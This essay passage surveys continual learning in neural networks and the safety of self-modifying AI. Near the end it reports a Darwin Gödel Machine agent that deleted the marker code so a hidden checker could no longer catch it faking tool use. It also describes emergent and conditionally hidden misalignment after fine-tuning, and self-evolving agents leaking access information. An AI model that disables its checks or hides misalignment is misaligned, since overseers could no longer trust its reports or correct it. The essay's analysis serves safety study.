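A network could remember everything it had learned and still become worse at learning new tasks. To measure this decline separately from forgetting, Dohare and colleagues gave networks long series of equally difficult tasks and tested them only on the current one. Each task was to tell apart two classes of photographs from a set of 1,000 classes, for example cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 images and was then tested on 200 others. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except those leading to the two output units, which were reset to zero.

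On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels. This decline happened at every learning rate that Dohare and colleagues tried, although the rate affected how soon it began.

In a second experiment, they trained an 18-layer network on five classes of photographs, then added five more at a time until it had 100. Telling more classes apart is harder, so at each stage they compared the network with a fresh one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but began to reduce it after 40 classes. By the end, the original network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

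The most dramatic failure was in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when the ground stayed the same, its performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The data still kept changing because the robot's behaviour determined what it experienced.

In the failing networks, many units had become inactive or nearly identical, and weights had often grown large. Some popular training techniques made the problem worse, including Adam, the method for setting step sizes that also caused trouble for new connections in language models.

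### Replacing little-used units

As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training plus the occasional replacement of a unit. At each step, the program estimates how much each unit contributes to the next layer by multiplying the size of its output by the combined size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The program keeps a running average of each unit's scores and periodically resets the unit with the lowest average.

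The reset unit gets small random incoming weights, as at the start of training. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. This also gives it a score of zero, which would make it the next candidate for replacement, so the program protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. The unit needs this time because its incoming weights get no gradient until its outgoing weights move away from zero. This is an extreme case of the weak training signal that Lillo and Cheney found in newly added units. They argue that new capacity makes a network better at learning only once training has integrated it, and they found that growth worked best when new units had time to be integrated before the task changed again.

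In the experiment with 100 classes, the program replaced only one of the 512 units in the last layer about every 200 updates. Over about a million updates, that implies more than 5,000 replacements in that layer, probably many of them in the same few places. With this method the network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch, and it finished with 76% accuracy on all 100 classes. The simulated robot kept improving throughout the experiment when the program also pulled every weight slightly towards zero.

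Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a continual source of random variation, but their own results don't quite support this. In the series of paired classes, the pull towards zero, which involves nothing random, was enough by itself to keep performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It did less well with the robot, where it made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on good behaviour. Random replacement therefore looks like the more reliable remedy, but not the only one.

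Continual backpropagation somewhat resembles synapse turnover in the brain. In both, the parts that contribute least are the most likely to be removed, their replacements arise partly by chance, and use affects which ones last. But continual backpropagation protects its newest units, whereas new dendritic spines are especially likely to be lost. It also replaces whole units, so the new neurons that appear in the dentate gyrus of adult rodents are a closer match than spines.

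The program only resets the weights of connections, and every connection stays available throughout, so this isn't rewiring in the strict sense either. It is also unclear whether brains need synapse turnover to remain able to learn, because the evidence for turnover comes mostly from counting spines in healthy animals, not from stopping the turnover to see whether learning declines.

### Later evidence and NeuMoSync

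Razavi Rohani and colleagues found loss of plasticity in some networks but not in others. They repeatedly gave photographs new random labels and tested a vision transformer, which is built much like a language model but processes images. Its accuracy averaged 60% over all the tasks but 47% over the last tenth. In larger networks of another type, with 18 and 50 layers, none of the methods they compared showed a clear loss of plasticity. They suggest these networks had spare capacity.

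This doesn't refute the earlier result, partly because the comparison included methods designed to preserve plasticity. Dohare and colleagues had also found a loss of plasticity in an 18-layer network. In a separate test with scrambled digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. They did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much, so we still don't know how badly years of continuous training would affect such models.

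NeuMoSync itself is an attempt to do better than simply preventing decline. It takes its inspiration from neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond and learn. The system has a main network that learns quickly, a slow-moving average of that network, and a small controller. For each input, the controller gives every unit four numbers. Two of them set how strongly the unit uses its fast and slow weights:

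weight in use = a × fast weight + b × slow weight

With a fast weight of 0.8, a slow weight of 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 1, the weight in use is 0.6. Of the other two numbers, one changes how the unit responds to negative totals and the other adds an offset to its output. The controller makes up only 5–8% of the system's parameters in the smaller networks, and ordinary training adjusts it along with the main network.

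On the photographs with random labels, NeuMoSync averaged 64.7% accuracy, compared with 38.2% for continual backpropagation. Knowing the old labels could not help with the new ones, so Razavi Rohani and colleagues infer that the system had learned something more general about how to memorise. When both systems started each task from random weights, NeuMoSync was slightly slower than continual backpropagation, which fits the idea that its advantage came from earlier tasks.

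The gain was much smaller on more ordinary problems. When the photographs stayed in their true groups and only the class names changed, NeuMoSync scored 92.8% and continual backpropagation 90.1%. NeuMoSync also needs to be combined with another method to retain what it learned earlier. With replay, it scored 41% on the old Tiny ImageNet tasks, more than replay alone but less than HAT.

When the task changed, the controller sharply reduced the influence of the fast weights, then restored it as learning proceeded. The stored weights can therefore stay fixed while the weights in use change from one input to the next. This makes it harder to distinguish a change in activity from a change in weights, but it doesn't add or remove connections.

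### Three ways a language model can adapt in use

A language model can use new information through its context, an external memory or changes to its weights. The context is the text the model is processing, including the user's instructions and any supplied documents. If the context includes a company's new address, the model can give that address even if its training data contained the old one. It does this through attention, a calculation that compares each piece of text with earlier pieces and draws information from the relevant ones.

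Information that exists only in a language model's context is lost when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form lasting new memories, which the patient H.M. had after his operation. A person with this condition still has old memories and can follow the present moment, much as a language model has what it learned in training and its current context.

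External memory works around the problem. Software saves notes from one session and inserts the useful ones into the context of a later session, so the overall system remembers even though the model's weights don't change. In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, records of earlier attempts accounted for most of the model's improvement, and updating the weights as well added little. But the notes help only if the software finds the right ones and the model can already use them.

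Updating the weights could make new knowledge part of the model itself. SEAL, a method MIT researchers introduced in 2025, lets a language model write its own training material. The model writes out some of the implications of a new passage, and a program then trains the model on them. Reinforcement learning favours the kinds of material that lead to better answers after this training. Repeated updates can still make the model forget some of what it learned from earlier passages.

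### Learning at several speeds

Nested Learning, which Behrouz and others introduced in 2025, treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. In a standard language model, attention responds to every new piece of text, while the weights in the other layers never change after training. Hope, a design based on Nested Learning, adds a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these two extremes.

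Suppose the slowest block updates once every 4,096 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A block that updates eight times as often does so every 512 tokens, and one that updates 64 times as often does so every 64. Each block accumulates corrections and applies them at the end of its interval. The fastest block can respond to a new topic within a paragraph, while the slowest changes only after a long stretch of text.

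This closely resembles Eagleman's idea that brain layers change at different speeds, and it adds a mechanism he left out. The engineers set the speeds in advance, so it matches the version of his hypothesis in which evolution gives each brain area a timetable.

The model can still forget, particularly when several blocks update at once, as all three would at token 4,096. Behrouz and colleagues therefore add a phase they call sleep, during which the model receives little or no new input. First, the program activates unused weights in a slower block and trains the enlarged model to reproduce what the smaller one had learned. It also deactivates some weights in the faster block to make room for new learning. The model then "dreams" by generating practice examples and training on them with reinforcement learning to strengthen recent knowledge and existing skills.

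Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped in tests of learning new facts, learning from a few examples, handling long texts and continual learning. Because the method activates weights as the model learns, it resembles structural plasticity more than ordinary training does. But engineers must provide the spare weights beforehand, and the analogy with human sleep is loose, since nobody knows whether human dreams serve the same purpose as dreaming in the method.

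### Whether deployed models change their weights

These methods show that a language model can keep changing its weights, but companies don't seem to do this routinely. In Google Research's *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026), Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni write that modern language models "remain largely static" once deployed. They had some reason to stress the problem because they were proposing a remedy, but they also work for a company that develops leading models, so they probably know how such models are used.

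Their statement describes the field in general, not any particular product, and "largely" allows for exceptions, so it does not establish that no leading model ever changes its weights in use. A chatbot's apparent learning is also weak evidence that its weights change in use. One that remembers last week's conversation may be reading saved notes, and one that knows about last month's news may have searched the web or be a newly trained model under the same name.

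Eagleman's fourth premise is still broadly right if it means that present machines don't keep changing their own connections during use, but it is wrong if it means that they can't learn anything from experience after training.

### Eagleman's predictions after six years

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Eagleman called GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, extremely impressive but very different from a brain. He thought that adding more parameters would not close the gap, and that artificial networks would have to become "much more sophisticated than units and synapses between them". He suspected that they would eventually be like the human brain, perhaps in 50 years.

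He also pointed out that people were judging GPT-3 by its best work, because someone had usually thrown out the bad passages before they saw the rest. This objection was fair in 2020, but it doesn't apply to tests in which a model works alone and a program checks the result.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, runs tests of this kind. It gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast, and that the gains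 were becoming harder to measure. Their update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

Progress is less impressive where success is harder to check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

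Frozen weights may partly explain these failures, since an employee gets better at a job over months, but the results don't establish this. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics, so the models may have had better training for those tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same model the same experience with and without lasting weight updates, then compare its judgement.

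How well "units and synapses" has held up depends on what Eagleman meant. Current language models are still mostly networks of units and weights. They also use attention, which creates temporary links between pieces of text, but so did GPT-3. Developers have since added much more training with rewards, tools and external memory. If Eagleman meant that networks of this basic kind could not do long, difficult intellectual work without brain-like rewiring, he was wrong.

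His main example of what they lacked was relevance, and he also said that infants can find their way around a complicated room. We can learn little about either from success on software tasks. Etter gives another reason to be cautious about copying biology for its own sake. Artificial networks are more like brains when they obey Dale's principle, which means having separate excitatory and inhibitory units. These networks can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if the inhibition is set up properly, but they don't learn better.

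The 50-year forecast runs to about 2070, so it is too early to judge. It also has no clear test, because a network might outperform people at almost every job done on a computer and still differ from a brain in how it learns, what goals it has and how it controls a body.

### Necessity and efficiency

If a model with fixed connections and frozen weights can complete a long and difficult programming task, then programming at that level doesn't require rewiring during use. This is evidence against the need for physical or numerical changes to continue for life. It doesn't show that learning can happen without such changes, because the model needed an enormous number of weight changes before anyone used it.

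Success also does not show that this is an efficient way to learn. Dohare and colleagues note that language models may train on a substantial portion of the internet. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read only about 3 billion words in 70 years. People evidently learn language from far less text. But they also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and they inherit a brain shaped by evolution, so the comparison cannot show how much of their advantage comes from rewiring.

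A model with frozen weights may also have to repeat work. If 1,000 sessions each require a 10,000-word manual, the model has to process 10 million words, although software can save and reuse some of the calculations. A model that learned the manual once could avoid much of this work. But one set of frozen weights can serve millions of people, while a model that learned separately from each user would need to store at least some separate weights for each one.

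The balance is different for a robot that faces conditions its designers did not foresee. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by Ying Wang, Oumayma Bounou, Yann LeCun and Mengye Ren on a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. If the lighting changes after training, or an object weighs less than expected, their method lets the model respond during planning instead of relying entirely on what it learned beforehand. This is closer to the ability Eagleman wanted in a Mars rover than anything in a programming test, and it doesn't require new connections.

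## How brain rewiring differs from an AI system modifying itself

A brain and a program can both change their own connections. An animal's synapses change under learning rules and drives that the animal did not choose and can barely edit, whereas a program could in principle rewrite its learning rule, its objective or the code that contains them.

| | Adult brain | Software that modifies itself |
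|---|---|---|
| What changes | The strength, number and placement of synapses | Weights, connections, learning rule, objective or code, depending on the design |
| What selects the change | Neural activity, chemical signals such as reward, and chance | A gradient, a test score or the system's own output |
| How fast | Minutes for strength, hours or days for a new synapse | As often as every input for weights, hours for a new version of the code |
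| Can people inspect it? | Only in fragments while the brain is alive | Yes, every number and line, though the meaning may be obscure |
| Can people undo it? | No, though the brain may relearn | Yes, if someone kept an earlier version |
| Can people copy it? | No | Yes, exactly and in any number |
| What stays fixed | Most basic drives and the biology of learning | Whatever the designers put out of the system's reach |

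The people in charge of an AI system have the advantage of being able to test an update on a copy and go back to the old version if it fails. But restoring old weights does not recall an email the system has already sent, or delete notes from it that other programs have saved. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, point out that one successful attack proves a system vulnerable, whereas proving that it has recovered requires checking the places where the bad influence could become active again.

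Copying also spreads mistakes, so a faulty update to a shared model can reach all its users, whereas a bad habit affects one person. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the possibility of goals and values also spreading between copies of a language model through shared memory.

### Drives that a brain can barely edit

An essay in Asterisk explains how Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two interacting parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little useful output at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely built in by evolution. It makes food rewarding and pain unpleasant, and its signals determine what the learning subsystem learns.

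The spines that researchers have watched form and disappear in the cortex and hippocampus all belong to the learning subsystem. If Byrnes is right, these spines can keep changing for decades while hunger, pain and the need for company stay much the same.

Byrnes's account has to explain how a fixed set of drives can respond to things they did not evolve to recognize. A scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, yet the brainstem contains no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that brain circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when tickling gives it a hint of danger in a safe situation. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come before laughter, and years later a joke can trigger the same response, even though the underlying drive hasn't changed.

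Some evidence supports this division. The essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if the detailed instructions that evolved were located there. But a variety of cell types shows only that these regions are complicated. Experiments that identified circuits for loneliness and mating in the mouse hypothalamus are more direct evidence. The details of the Thought Assessors remain largely untested.

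Byrnes (2026) acknowledges in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. They think it contains innate modules. If they are right, Byrnes has drawn the boundary in the wrong place, but even more of the brain's machinery would be outside the animal's control.

The steering subsystem is also somewhat plastic, but Byrnes replies that plasticity only means that an algorithm contains quantities that can change, as a video game tracks a player's health. By that reasoning, synapses in a hunger circuit could change, and hunger would still make the animal look for food.

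Songbirds show that fixed drives do not guarantee fixed goals. A young bird memorises the song of an older one, and its dopamine neurons then respond according to how closely its own notes match that memory. The bird has an evolved drive to match a song but learns from experience which song to match, so two birds with identical drives can end up with different goals.

People can influence their drives from outside, for instance by taking a drug that reduces appetite, but nobody can decide to stop finding pain unpleasant. In software, the equivalent change could be a one-line edit. Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-like AI to have a slot for the reward function, where programmers could put whatever they wanted.

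The programmers would then control the objective, and the AI could change it only if it had permission to write to the code that defines it. Even then, a program that judged edits by its current objective would usually have a reason to leave that objective alone, because the edited program would pursue a different one.

### A weight matrix that changes how it learns

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that could read and change any of its own weights, including those that controlled the changes. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a more practical version that he and his colleagues built.

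In an ordinary layer, a table of weights W turns an input x into an output y. In this design, W also produces a key k, a query q and a number β that sets the size of the next change:

y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

new W = W + σ(β) × (W φ(q) − W φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)

Here φ turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, σ converts β into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another to make a table. The network computes W's current outputs for the key and the query, then changes W so that its output for the key will be closer to the output just computed for the query.

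In the simplest case, the key selects a single column of W. Suppose one entry in that column is 0.2, the query returns 0.8 in the same position, and σ(β) is 0.5. The entry moves halfway, to 0.5. If it belongs to the row that produces β, the next input that selects this column will get a step size of σ(0.5), about 0.62, instead of σ(0.2), about 0.55, so the network has changed how fast it will learn next time.

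Irie and colleagues tested the design on a stream of images that switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. The network received the correct label for each image one step after predicting it. It classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for a similar network in which the weights that control learning stay fixed. The two networks were almost equally accurate on the characters.

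They also trained networks on six video games at once. On new levels, the self-modifying network scored 20.0, the one with fixed control weights 18.6, and a version without self-modification 15.3. Scores varied by almost two points between tests, so only the advantage over the version without self-modification is clear.

It is debatable whether this network changes its learning rule. The formula above never changes, just as the BCM equation stays the same while its threshold slides. The network can set its own step sizes, but in the games they varied only between 0.50 and 0.65. However, the matrix also controls which of its entries change and what they change towards, which gives it much more influence over its own learning than a single threshold would.

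Irie and colleagues mention Eagleman's livewired brain as another possible motivation for their design. The resemblance is limited, because their self-modifying matrix, W, was reset to its trained starting values at the end of every game. Ordinary training set only those starting values. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which applies the same kind of matrix to continual learning, describes them as encoding the seed of the self-modification algorithm.

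People chose the training objective, but it is not used to supervise the changes W makes after training. Irie and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees these changes will preserve the objective in the long run.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber also proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

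Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and the Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. It then repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
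3. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, took about two weeks and produced roughly one new agent every four hours. The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were fairly ordinary, such as replacing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and picking the best.

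The language model's weights stayed the same, so the gains came entirely from the code around it. These gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

Keeping an archive of earlier versions also helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder.

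The agents could not edit the language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents edit the procedure that proposes improvements. This brought no clear advantage in coding, but it helped in other fields. Agents' accuracy at predicting which papers a conference had accepted rose from 0% to 71%, although they scored zero at first only because their answers were in the wrong format. The model and the tests stayed fixed, and *Hyperagents* does not claim that the improvements made further improvement faster.

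Even with a fixed objective, agents did not always do what the researchers wanted. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop the model from inventing the results of tools it had not run. The agents' code recorded a marker whenever the model really used a tool. A hidden checker then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would show that it was faking tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

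So preventing a system from editing its objective is not enough if it can still edit what the objective measures. People do something similar when they take drugs that feel rewarding without providing anything that reward evolved to encourage. In this case the researchers could find the responsible edit because the archive recorded every change.

The self-referential matrix and the Darwin Gödel Machine both differ from AI that helps to build a successor. When engineers use a language model to write training code for the next model, the old model doesn't change, and people can compare the two before releasing the new one. The self-referential matrix changes while it is working, so there is no time for such a comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls in between, because it alters a copy of itself and keeps the original. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later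 system, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while it works on a problem.

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not yet retrain its own language model, a step Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. SEAL already lets a model write material for its own training, though people still choose the training procedure. In experiments, ordinary fine-tuning has changed more of a model's behavior than anyone intended, and self-training could do the same.

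### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning that it was insecure. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

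*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked to show the effect, but only 6% were on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. So the flaws in the code cannot fully explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

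*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this explanation. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance produced the same effect. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning.

Inside versions of GPT-4o that became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, researchers found a pattern of activity that is strongest when the text quotes morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the normal GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice and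 who also do other bad things.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and found this effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before its behaviour elsewhere measurably worsened. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

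Stopping early is good advice for a single round of fine-tuning, but a system that learns throughout its life never reaches a final step. It would need some way to tell when it had learned enough about each new subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards, so some advance warning may be possible.

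Researchers chose the training data in all these experiments, so none of the models modified itself. The results matter for self-modifying systems because a model that trains on its own experience could encounter similar examples that nobody has checked.

### When one test is no longer enough

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests before deployment. The results still apply six months later if its weights are frozen. But if CodeBot learns from its users, it may pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, and the test results would then no longer describe the model in use.

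Current safety methods also depend on timing. Developers usually do safety training near the end, so no later training can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes more broadly that many techniques for testing and aligning models assume a single, unchanging model.

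Freezing an agent's weights doesn't prevent all unwanted changes, because the agent can also change through its notes, tools and saved procedures. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that update their own memory and skills with matching agents that do not. In one example, the updated agent disclosed access information that the unchanged agent kept private. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents could also create insecure tools and reuse them.

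The problem does not necessarily go away with more experience, either. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured agents' safety in a simulated household after every 20 steps of learning. Attacks on the agents soon succeeded more often, and none returned to its original level of safety. Such simulations show that the decline can happen, but not how common it is among products in use.

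### Whether more training can repair a model's values

Continued training could also keep a model's values aligned. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to the insecure code. If misalignment comes from strengthening the wrong character, a few good examples may be enough to restore the right one. Developers of a system that learns continually could therefore mix such examples into its training.

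*CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) suggests that a network's core values could be made harder to change than its other beliefs, perhaps using elastic weight consolidation or replay. These methods have a mixed record, since networks that used them on long series of photographs still lost much of what they had learned earlier. Values may be easier to preserve than photograph labels, but we can't assume so, and a method that preserved good values would preserve bad ones just as well.

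A repair can also look more complete than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model did well on the standard questions. But when instructed to format its answers as computer code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, while the original model gave none.

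At that rate, a tester would need about 730 answers in the right format to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. If the model kept learning, the tester would have to repeat the test regularly.

Mixing good and bad examples in the same training set hid much more misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's ordinary answers were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when it had to answer in the form of code. Following bad training with good training worked far better, which supports the optimists. However, Dubiński and colleagues knew which cue to try because they had chosen the bad data. The developers of a system that had learned from millions of conversations might not know which cues to try.

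### How much comfort to take from human stability

Most people keep roughly the same character for decades while their synapses form and disappear, so values can survive constant physical change. Like Eagleman's existence proof, though, this does not show how to build a machine with the same property.

Ordinary synapse turnover is also a much gentler change than training, because turnover is partly random, whereas fine-tuning pushes many weights towards a single goal. Suppose a trait depends on the sum of 10,000 connections, and each connection changes by 0.01. If the changes go up and down at random, the sum will typically shift by about 1. If training pushes them all in the same direction, the sum will shift by 100.

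Human learning can also push people in one direction, as in Eagleman's example of the crowd, and then they do change. When people stay the same, they do so partly because their drives hardly change, their brains have restraints such as perineuronal nets, and their friends and laws discourage sudden changes. A machine would have only the restraints people gave it.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, suggest exploring one such restraint, a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This part would perform some of the functions of Byrnes's steering subsystem. It would also need information that the rest of the system could not tamper with, as the agent that removed the markers shows. One source of such information for the steering subsystem is the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects movement, faces and threats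 before the cortex has finished processing the scene.
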